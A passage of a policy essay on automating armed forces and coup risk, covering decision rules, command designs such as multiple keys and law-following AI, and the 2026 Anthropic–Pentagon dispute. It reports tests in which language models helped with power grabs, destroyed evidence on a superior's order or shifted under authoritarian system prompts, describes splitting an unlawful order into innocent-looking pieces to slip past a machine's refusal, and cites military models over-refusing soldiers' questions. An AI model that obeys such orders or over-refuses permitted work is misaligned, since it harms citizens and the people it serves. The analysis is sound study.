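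How far safeguards should come first depends on how much they reduce the military gain. If they remove a share s of the added domestic risk and a share k of the military gain, they are worth having unless A/H is greater than (s/k) × (d/f). In the example, s is a half and k is a tenth, which gives a limit of 2.5. If the safeguards remove half the military gain, the limit falls to 0.5, and a minister who thinks the two disasters equally bad should prefer the fast plan without them. People who call for safeguards therefore need to show the loss in military gain as well as the reduction in domestic risk.

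Amodei wants democracies to arm themselves with AI, but "carefully and within limits". He would allow every use for national defence except those that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He says fully autonomous weapons are harder to judge because they could help defend a country such as Taiwan. His main fear about them, like the minister's, is that too few people would have "fingers on the button".

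Amodei gives several reasons not to rely on existing defences against a foreign rival. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, deceive the people who operate nuclear weapons or disable the satellites that detect a launch. A rival might also win through surveillance and propaganda without creating a clear moment for nuclear retaliation. In a second essay, from June 2026, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

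In the terms of the rule, Amodei thinks that A, H and f are all very large and that good safeguards have little downside, so he favors the fast plan with safeguards. The assumption about safeguards is the weakest, because requiring more people to approve an attack takes time that advocates of speed say an army will not have. Anthropic also has interests at stake. It has a $200 million Pentagon contract, and critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder. It is also in a dispute with the Pentagon. These interests are a reason to test his assumptions, which the minister can do with her own war games, but they don't show that he is wrong.

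### How far to trust the answer

The rule is only as reliable as the guesses put into it. Suppose the minister's advisers think that f lies between 0.2 and 2 points and d between 0.1 and 5. The break-even ratio could be anything from 0.05 to 25, and a single figure of 0.5 would give her false confidence. She can still use the rule in reverse, starting from how bad she considers each disaster. If she considers them about equally bad, she should ask her staff to show that speed lowers the chance of defeat by more points than it raises the chance of a seizure. That is a narrower claim, which they can debate using evidence.

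The two risks are also correlated. If AI advances quickly, robots will be more useful both in war and in a coup, so f and d will probably rise together. She should therefore average each over the possible futures before dividing, because averaging the separate ratios can give the wrong answer.

One disaster can also cause the other. Suppose that one in four defeats by a foreign rival leads to a seizure of power, perhaps because officers blame the government for losing. Each point by which speed lowers the chance of defeat then also lowers the chance of a seizure by a quarter of a point. In the first example, this halves d to 0.25 points, and the break-even ratio falls to 0.25. Defeat can also help end a dictatorship, as when Argentina's loss in the Falklands in 1982 hastened the fall of its junta.

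A mistake about time could distort the result even more. The minister estimated earlier that a two-year delay would raise the chance of defeat by 0.4 points, and that obedient machines would raise the chance of a seizure by 0.8 points over ten years. If she buys the same machines two years later, she avoids only two years of the added domestic risk, or about 0.16 points, so the ratio of domestic risk avoided to foreign risk added is 0.4. Using the full ten-year figure would give a ratio of 2 and make delay seem the better choice. Delay is worth much more if her engineers use the two years to develop safeguards. If these halve the danger for the other eight years, the delay prevents 0.48 points in all, and the ratio is 1.2.

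She might also use the time to find out which of her guesses is right. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that speed would add 0.5 points or 5 points to the domestic risk, and considers the two disasters equally bad. If she has to decide now, the slow plan is best, with an expected harm of 3.5. If she could learn which figure is right from a year of exercises with mock plotters, she could choose the fast plan with safeguards if it is 0.5 and stay with the slow plan if it is 5. That would lower her expected harm to about 3.2, even after allowing for the lost year.

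This assumes that a year's delay loses only a tenth of the ten-year benefit. If the rival's lead compounds, the delay could lose most of it. On the other hand, waiting is easier to reverse. She can still buy robots next year if she keeps her infantry, but she can't quickly rebuild six brigades after dismissing 21,000 trained soldiers.

### Other ways to decide

If the minister doesn't trust her probabilities, she could choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. Her regret in a given future is the expected harm of her plan minus that of the best plan for that future. The table uses the same illustrative figures, with both disasters scored at 100. Its last row adds a future in which the slow plan raises the chance of defeat by ten points instead of one.

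| What turns out to be true | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Regret if fast with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed adds little domestic risk | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Speed adds ten times as much | 0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Speed adds little, and delay is disastrous | 9.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

If she considers only the first two rows, the slow plan has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.65. This holds even if she thinks the second row is very unlikely, whereas under the expected-harm rule she would choose speed with safeguards if that row's chance was below about 29%. If she adds the third row, speed with safeguards has the smallest maximum regret. Minimising regret doesn't require her to estimate how likely each future is, but it gives whoever draws up the list great influence over the result. For example, a general staff could get the answer it wanted by adding one row that was frightening enough.

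She could instead set a fixed ceiling on domestic risk, similar to the limits regulators set for nuclear power stations. Suppose she refuses any plan that raises the ten-year chance of a seizure above 0.8%. In the first example, she rejects the fast plan, at 1%, and can accept the version with safeguards, at 0.75%. If the added risk is ten times larger, she rejects both. A ceiling protects her from an inflated estimate of the foreign threat, because it allows no exceptions for military benefit. For the same reason, it would make her reject a plan slightly over the limit even if the plan halved a serious chance of conquest.

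Nobody can tell a risk of 0.75% from one of 0.85%, so if the ceiling is a percentage, officials will be tempted to adjust their guesses until the plan passes. The minister would do better to base the limit on something her umpires can count, such as how many people a plotter must win over before he can use the machines. She can reject any plan that falls short of that number and use the expected-harm rule to choose among the rest.

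She should write down her value for A/H before her staff show her the break-even ratio, and ask a few legislators from different parties to do the same. Suppose a plan is justified only if defeat is at least twice as bad as a seizure. If officials who had called the two equally bad then say defeat is three times as bad, they are defending a decision they have already made. It is also a bad sign if the estimate of domestic risk falls just after a budget cut removes the safeguards.

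## Choosing which forces to automate and who can command them

The minister has so far treated automation as a single package, with a break-even ratio of 0.5 in her illustrative case. That ratio is an average over very different machines. An underwater drone that hunts submarines can't guard the doors of a parliament, and robots that can do so add little to the defence of a port. If she decides on each type of machine separately, she may get most of the protection with only a small part of the danger.

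### Sorting forces by their use in the capital

Whoever decides which forces to automate needs to estimate how much each type of machine would help against the rival and how much it would help somebody hold the capital for a day. To hold a capital, a plotter has to control a few buildings and the streets between them, keep crowds back and find the people who might organise resistance. Armed ground robots, surveillance systems and small drones that fly between buildings suit this work well, while missile interceptors and undersea drones are of little use for it.

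The table divides her earlier totals among four groups. The figures are invented, and both changes are in percentage points over ten years.

| Group | Fall in the chance of defeat | Rise in the chance of a seizure | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and undersea drones | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mine clearing and supply | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Guided strike drones and reconnaissance at the front | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
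| Armed ground robots, urban drone swarms and city surveillance | 0.15 | 0.35 | 2.3 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

If she considers defeat and a seizure of power equally bad, she should buy only the groups with a ratio below 1. She then gets 85% of the military gain with 30% of the added domestic risk. If each disaster counts as 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 2.8, compared with 3.0 if she buys everything and 3.5 on the slow timetable.

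She should therefore start with missile defence and undersea drones, then buy mine-clearing and supply systems, then guided drones for the front, and leave armed ground robots and urban swarms until last. Geography could change how far down the list she goes. If the rival has robot units on a shared land border, the last group might lower her chance of defeat by 0.5 points instead of 0.15. Its ratio would then fall to 0.7, and she should buy it too, but still last. The US Army is not following such a sequence, since Telle's instructions gave mine-clearing systems and combat vehicles the same 2028 deadline.

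### When a machine changes jobs

A sceptic could object that these categories don't limit how equipment can be used. A tracked supply vehicle can carry a machine gun, and an armoured mine-clearer can push through a barricade. Drones that watch a front line can follow demonstrators, and an air-defence battery near the capital can shoot down aircraft bringing loyal troops. Forethought likewise argues that robots and the factories that build them should be judged by what they could do or produce, whatever their official purpose.

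Automating unarmed transport is also risky, because the minister would be removing people who have stopped coups without firing a shot. In Algiers, pilots flew their aircraft out of the plotters' reach, and in Seoul, officers delayed the helicopters.

She can test the objection by tripling the domestic risk of the first three groups. The ratio rises only to 0.07 for missile defence and undersea drones and to 0.6 for mine clearing and supply, so both groups are still worth buying. For guided drones and reconnaissance, in the middle of her list, it rises to 1.5, so she should hold back until she has better safeguards.

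The time and number of people needed to get a system into the capital, armed and working, are a better measure of coup risk than its label. The attempt in Seoul was over in about six hours, so a machine that needs two days and forty technicians is of little use to a plotter. The official choosing which forces to automate can add to that time by basing machines far from the capital, storing their ammunition under a separate command and keeping human pilots in transport aircraft and helicopters. She should require separate storage only away from threatened borders, because near one it could be disastrous in a surprise attack. She should redo the estimate if a contract adds gun mounts to supply vehicles or an exercise brings border units to the capital.

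Forethought tentatively suggests a stricter rule that fully autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens and only human soldiers could deal with an insurrection. But a row of robots can keep legislators out of a building without firing. A foreign enemy could also send soldiers without insignia, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014, and the weapons might misidentify them as citizens and hold fire.

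### Five ways to command the machines

Even if she plans carefully which machines to buy first, some will be dangerous in the wrong hands, so she has to decide who can command them. There are five main designs, which she can combine.

| Machines act on the orders of | Protection against a general | Protection against a president | Cost in speed | How a foreign enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
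| The head of state | Strong | None | Very low, unless nobody can reach him | Kill, isolate or impersonate one person |
| The normal hierarchy | Weak near the top | Moderate, if officers refuse or stall | About the same as today | Jam communications or kill commanders |
| Several officials together | Strong, unless he has allies among them | Depends on who appoints them | Minutes to hours | Kill or blackmail one of them |
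| Commanders, with a judicial veto | Strong if judges are safe | Strong if judges are independent | Low if the veto comes afterwards, hours if judges must approve first | Forge a veto or attack the court |
| Commanders, but the AI refuses unlawful orders | Strong if it recognises the plot | Strong if it recognises the plot | Low if the AI decides, high if it consults lawyers | Make a lawful defence look unlawful |

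The last design comes from legal scholars. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, unlike "AI henchmen", whose loyalty has no such limit. Lawfare illustrates the difference with a hypothetical from US Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders SEAL Team Six, a Navy special forces unit, to assassinate a political rival. The sailors would have a legal duty to refuse, but an AI henchman would carry out the order, undeterred by the threat of prison.

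### "Surround the legislature and admit no one"

Suppose 300 robots in the capital receive this order at ten in the evening, either from a president who expects to lose a vote that night or from a chief of staff who wants to overthrow the president.

If the machines obey the head of state, the president can use them to set up his cordon within minutes, but the general can't command them on his own authority. The general could still capture the president and force him to authorise the order, or steal his credentials. The designers also have to decide when the machines should stop obeying a president. If they accept his codes until his own office cancels them, he can keep commanding them after the legislature has removed him.

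In the normal hierarchy, the order has to pass through human officers. Forethought suggests giving many junior officers small groups of machines, so that a general can't command a large force without their help. But a cordon doesn't require a large force. Suppose 30 captains each control a company of 100 machines, a cordon takes three companies, and each captain has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. A plotter who knows the captains and can choose among them has about a 96% chance of finding three who will obey. If a lottery decides which three companies are on duty, the chance that all three captains obey is under 1%. The true chance would be higher, because captains who see one company obey may conclude that the plotter is winning. Even so, the minister should pay as much attention to who sets the duty roster as to how many officers are on it.

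The number of officials who must approve an order affects both the risk of a power grab and the army's ability to respond to an attack. Suppose the president, the defence minister and the speaker of the legislature each hold a key, and each of the other two has a 10% chance of helping the president plot. If any two keys are enough, he gets approval for his cordon 19% of the time. If he needs all three, he gets it 1% of the time. Now suppose a foreign attack gives each official a 10% chance of being out of reach. The army can act 97% of the time if it needs two keys, but only 73% of the time if it needs three. The minister can require three keys in the capital and fewer at the front. A 10% chance of helping the president is also far too low for a defence minister who owes him her job, so she shouldn't count her own key as much of a check on him.

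Under a judicial veto, the machines would start carrying out an order immediately, and a duty judge could stop them. This would not delay soldiers at the front, but during a power grab the judge would have to act before legislators lost the chance to vote. In Seoul, they voted about two and a half hours after the president declared martial law. A president might also cut the court's communications first, and the machines would then continue because no veto could reach them. Requiring a judge's approval in advance would close that gap, but a lawful government facing a rebel battalion would then have to find a judge before it could defend itself.

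In a country whose constitution protects the legislature's right to meet, law-following machines should refuse the order from either plotter. The president could respond by claiming that there is a bomb in the building. Police do sometimes clear parliaments for that reason, so the machines would have to check whether the speaker agreed and whether the members could meet somewhere else. He could also split the order among several units, telling one to hold a street, another to park across a gate and a third to check passes against a list, so that no single unit would receive an instruction that looked illegal.

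Any veto that can stop a president from using robots to surround the legislature can also stop loyal robots from breaking up a rebel general's cordon there. If rebel soldiers have already reached the legislature, a judge or key-holder who sympathises with them can keep the robots in their depot. Courts have sided with the army before. In June 2009 the Supreme Court of Honduras ordered the arrest of President Manuel Zelaya, and soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica. Governments across the Americas condemned his removal as a coup. The minister could require three keys to send robots to the legislature but only one to withdraw them. That would hamper the president, but a rebel general with a key could then withdraw the robots guarding the legislature and send in his own troops.

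### Why standing idle is not neutral

Programming military machines to do nothing when the president, the legislature and the courts disagree about who is in charge could help a usurper who already occupies the seat of government, because he benefits when everyone else stays still. As Davidson argued, he may then need only a small loyal force.

A rule that machines do nothing during a dispute over command also has to specify whether they freeze in place or return to their depots. If they freeze, any cordon they have formed around the legislature stays in place. Sending them back to their depots would leave the legislature to whoever has human soldiers nearby. A foreign enemy could exploit either rule by forging a court order or a presidential decree on the morning of an invasion, so neither should apply to units defending the border.

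Davidson told AXRP that the question has to be answered, because a fully automated military will either side with somebody or let somebody win. Protecting a procedure might be a better default for the machines than staying idle. They would keep the legislature open to all its members, keep all other forces out, and follow the result of a vote on who holds office. In Seoul, that would have let the 190 members vote without climbing past soldiers. The rule would fail if most legislators were part of the plot, or if two groups each claimed to be the legislature after an election.

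### Shared control of nuclear weapons

Governments have decades of experience in sharing control of dangerous weapons. American missile crews work under a two-person rule, so no officer can launch alone. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, which made it much harder for a local commander or an ally to use one without permission. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the problem the "always/never dilemma": the weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never otherwise.

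These controls protect much better against officers than against presidents. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. Officers confirm that the order comes from the president and may refuse it if it is illegal, but nobody has a formal veto. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, defense secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual White House orders. He had no clear authority to do that, and machines that obeyed only the president would not have checked with him.

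The Soviet Union gave nuclear briefcases to its leader, its defence minister and its chief of the general staff. In August 1991 plotters held Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea, cut his telephone lines and took control of his briefcase. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, was one of the plotters and already had his own. Giving briefcases to three people offered less protection than it seemed to, because the plotters ended up with control of them.

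Shared control can also lapse while the rules stay the same. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the US Air Force disliked having an unlocking code for its missiles and kept it set to eight zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this. If the minister's officers think that extra keys slow them down, they may find similar shortcuts, so her inspectors should test the locks themselves instead of relying on the written procedures.

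Robots need a different version of these controls because they could be used to occupy a parliament, a task for which nuclear weapons are poorly suited. Governments also hardly ever have to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, while robot units would receive thousands of orders a day, too many for three officials to approve. The officials could instead approve changes in what the machines are permitted to do, such as entering the capital with ammunition, and leave ordinary orders to the officers in charge. Forethought proposes something similar, in which larger changes in objectives need approval from more people. It also recommends a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgment. But an enemy who found the switch could disarm the country, so no single switch should reach every unit.

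### Setting one force against another

A government can maintain several forces that check each other instead of sharing control of one. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin used data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the regular army. Rival forces are harder for a plotter to coordinate, and their members have reason to resist because they may lose their jobs or their lives if he wins.

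The same arrangement can provoke a coup, because regular officers resent a new force that takes their money and status. De Bruin also found that counterbalancing can turn a failed or half-successful coup into a civil war, since two armed organisations have reasons to keep fighting. In Sudan, President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces from militias, partly as a counterweight to the army. The two forces together removed him in April 2019 and seized power from civilians in October 2021, then went to war with each other in April 2023.

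The minister could keep a human brigade near the capital as a counterweight to robot units at the border. A plotter who controlled the robots would then have to fight the brigade, and its soldiers could still refuse the president's orders. Two rival robot forces would be riskier. In a civil war, human soldiers can desert or surrender, but obedient machines would keep fighting for as long as their commanders could supply them with power and ammunition. This is an inference, since no country has fought such a war.

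Who commands the counterweight force matters as much as its strength. A presidential guard is well placed to stop a general's coup, but not one led by the president. On 3 January 2025, South Korea's Presidential Security Service blocked investigators who had a warrant to arrest Yoon, the impeached president. The investigators arrested him twelve days later, when many guards chose not to resist. Robots programmed to obey the presidential office would have kept blocking the arrest if ordered to. If the minister keeps a force in the capital to protect the legislature, the president should not be able to choose its commander alone.

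### How language models respond to power grabs and illegal orders

Law-following AI would help only if it could recognise an unlawful order and would refuse it. In 2026, several teams tested whether language models do this. Such models may well interpret orders for automated brigades, though researchers have not publicly tested a brigade itself.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help in shifting power. On average, models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power and nobody would lose it, and 23.6% of those in which the user wanted to take power from somebody else. Within the second group, they refused 13.8% of requests when the loser was one person and 41.3% when it was a whole society. Refusals therefore seem to rise with the stakes, but the models still helped with more than half of the requests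 to take power from a whole society.

Those figures don't show how often a model would obey an illegal order. The requests named no illegal methods, so helping was sometimes reasonable. The models also answered a single message with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they refused 20.3% of a comparison set of sensitive requests that had nothing to do with power. For the minister, how much refusals varied may matter more than the average. Refusal rates changed with the nationalities involved and the language of the request, so a plotter with time to experiment could look for a version that the machines would accept.

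*The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios that were more openly authoritarian, such as building a system to identify and disrupt protesters. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Hall then asked for routine code changes whose authoritarian purpose was plain from the rest of the program, and all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose.

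Hall used other language models to score the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human judgments. Even so, his coding result suggests that models that refuse a plan may still carry out its parts. This matters if a president splits his order into a street to hold, a gate to block and a list to check. A law-following army would need some system that checks all the orders together, and plotters would want to control that system.

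Models differed just as widely in how they responded to illegal orders from a superior. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a scenario, run ten times with each model, in which a chief executive told an AI agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violent crime. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time, Grok-4 obeyed half the time, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 never did. Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities. Companies have since replaced several of these models, so the minister should use the test as evidence of how much models vary, not as a guide to which one to buy.

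Knowing the law is a smaller obstacle. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about military law and rules of engagement, and their average accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%. But even 95% would be too low for a machine that checked every order. If an army gave 10,000 orders, one of them unlawful, and the machine misjudged 5%, it would probably catch the unlawful order but would also wrongly refuse about 500 lawful ones. Officers would soon learn to override refusals without reading them. In the capital, where armed units might receive 20 lawful orders a year, the same error rate would produce about one false refusal, and somebody could investigate it properly.

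A plotter who controls the machines' standing instructions may not need to trick them. *AuAu* (2026) found that a simple authoritarian system prompt, the text an operator gives a model before users interact with it, greatly increased authoritarian tendencies in models' answers, and only two of 17 models were robust. The minister's command design should therefore cover changes to those instructions as well as orders to move. Otherwise, one official with access to the text could get around all three keys.

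Machines that respect rules could also end up enforcing a usurper's rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time. They engaged with the reasons for doubting the rule in 57.5% of cases, but often refused anyway. If a president closed the legislature and ruled by decree, machines with the same habit might treat his decrees as law and refuse to help the people resisting him.

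Military customers are asking for fewer refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that supplies military AI, found in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that models refused up to 98.2% of realistic questions from soldiers. They argue for reducing refusals to zero. Their complaint is reasonable when a soldier needs to know how a terrorist bomb works. But if an army removes every refusal for that reason, its models will also no longer refuse to help seize the legislature.

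### May a machine refuse an elected commander?

A general who dislikes law-following AI can argue that it is undemocratic, because voters elect a president or parliament to command the armed forces, not a robot or the engineers who trained it. Hall recounts that when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* predicts that even law-abiding armies will reject weapons that refuse orders, because they want machines that extend their will. It also cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that only humans can make legal judgments, since only humans can be held accountable for the harm.

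The main reply is that an elected commander has no right to give unlawful orders. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that laws passed by elected legislatures are a more legitimate limit on AI than its developers' moral values. Courts can also settle what the law means, and legislators can change it. Limits that prevent unlawful acts matter especially for governments, because immunity and pardons often protect officials from punishment afterwards. On this view, a machine that refuses an order to surround the legislature supports civilian control, because the legislature is part of the civilian government.

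A machine that follows the law could be more obedient than today's officers. Most of the colonels in the American war-college survey thought senior officers may sometimes disobey a lawful order that is immoral or unwise, whereas the machine would carry it out. The Red Cross's point applies more strongly to a machine that decides to kill than to one that refuses to, although a wrongful refusal in battle can also get people killed.

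The reply doesn't settle who interprets the law when a military AI has only minutes to decide. The workshop's participants left open whether a machine should follow the wording of a statute or its purpose, and how strictly it should apply laws that people rarely enforce to the letter. The AI could predict what a court would decide. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that anyone who captured the Supreme Court would then control the army too, so he suggested predicting what judges would decide if they acted in good faith. That protects against corrupt judges, but it lets a machine conclude that the country's highest court is wrong.

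Davidson's host, Daniel Filan, worried that an automated army could be too obedient to the law. The American colonies broke the law when they left Britain, and such an army might have made that impossible. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of law-following AI could lock in too much. Letting machines refuse on moral grounds as well would leave more room for justified lawbreaking, but it would weaken the reply to the democratic objection. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether machines should refuse orders that appear manifestly unlawful, that otherwise breach the law of war or national rules of engagement, or that appear immoral or unethical. A machine that could refuse on moral grounds might overrule an elected commander who had broken no law.

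The minister can more easily defend a much narrower standard. She can ask the legislature to pass a short list of things that armed machines may never do at home, such as keeping its members out or detaining judges. Engineers can test the machines against that list thousands of times, including with orders split into innocent-looking pieces, and voters can see who wrote it. The ordinary hierarchy would command the machines at the front, with human lawyers advising as they do now. Armed machines could enter the capital only with all three keys, and the list would still bind them there. Until those tests succeed, she can buy the missile defences and undersea drones without replacing her infantry.

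## Buying military AI without handing control to one supplier or office

The three keys and the list of forbidden acts work only if the machines' software enforces them. A company will write that software, and an office in the ministry will choose the company, accept the product and install later versions. Either could undo the command arrangements without changing the written rules. The minister can guard against this when she decides how many suppliers to use, what the contract permits, what inspectors examine before the machines enter service, and who can change the machines afterwards.

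### How many suppliers

Using several suppliers protects a government mainly against the companies it buys from. Forethought warned that the head of a company could build a secret loyalty into military AI, and that a hacker could take over many units at once if they shared code. Either person would control fewer machines if brigades used different software.

Suppose a defence minister is buying AI software for six brigades, and each supplier independently has a 2% chance over ten years of delivering software that secretly obeys a plotter. If one company equips all six brigades, there is a 2% chance that a plotter controls the whole force. If three companies equip two brigades each, the chance that at least one company's software is disloyal rises to about 6%, but the chance that two or more companies' software is disloyal falls to about 0.1%. Using three suppliers is safer if the four remaining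 brigades would defend the legislature. If the minister has set them to stand idle in a constitutional crisis, two brigades may be enough for a plotter to seize power, in which case using three suppliers nearly triples the risk.

Using three suppliers also costs more than using one. If the machines cost $2 billion and each company's design costs another $300 million to develop and test, the total is $2.9 billion with three suppliers and $2.3 billion with one, a difference of about a quarter. The whole force isn't ready until the slowest supplier delivers. Mechanics need three sets of parts, and the brigades need a common standard for exchanging maps and orders. A flaw in that standard would expose all six brigades, so it needs the most careful inspection.

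Counting company names can mislead the minister, because three robot makers may all use the same AI model. The Pentagon spread its contracts for advanced AI, worth up to $200 million, among Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам* reports. But other contractors build these companies' models into their products. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, American contractors may now have to trace where they use Anthropic's products, directly or indirectly. The minister should ask contractors for a list of those uses before she signs.

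Having several suppliers can also help a president who wants obedient AI, because only one company has to agree to provide it. If each of four suppliers independently has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees is 76%. Procurement officials therefore can't rely on the suppliers' scruples and have to consider what the contract lets each side do.

### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute over this. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes both sides' emails, memos and public posts.

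American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it a contract for advanced AI in July 2025.

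That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The reliability argument would no longer apply once the models improved, so a limit based on it alone would end just as the models became capable enough to be used in a coup.

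Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore less about what the military planned to do than about who could forbid it. Parnell's statement doesn't bind the current secretary or the next one.

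Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

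Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The next day Michael nevertheless told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

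OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". His account is weak evidence of the deal's terms because he was describing a rival's contract on the day he lost his own. Hegseth's January strategy is better evidence because it requires an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. A laboratory that has signed since then has probably accepted that clause, though its contract may add technical safeguards.

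### Two lawsuits, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

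| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because contract talks failed |
| Failure to hear Anthropic first | Violated due process | Harmless |
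| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The court did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Both incidents look less serious in the California record. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the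 company did not object.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, since it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). News outlets have not reported a decision since.

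At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its contracts under the 2018 law, but Lin's permanent injunction blocked the other designation. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of news coverage. He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a broader ban than the two restrictions in the court record. He also said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities", although the same article reports that the military had used it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

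### Who may forbid a lawful use?

The Pentagon's principle is that an elected government, not a private company, should decide which lawful uses to make of the technology it buys. Thayer (2026) defends this principle in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses, the military can't be sure a vital system will work when needed.

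The principle works less well when the president is breaking the law. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful. In Seoul, the president and his defence minister insisted that their orders were legal. A supplier that had signed such a clause would have had to accept their word or breach its contract.

The California district court found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only on paper. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. Its supporters hold that a supplier's limits are a check that a president can't remove alone, but a president ready to close the legislature by force is unlikely to be deterred by a contract. Anthropic's refusal did make the Pentagon's demand public and force it to look elsewhere, which could deprive a plotter of secrecy and perhaps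 delay him by some months, but it could not stop a coup already under way.

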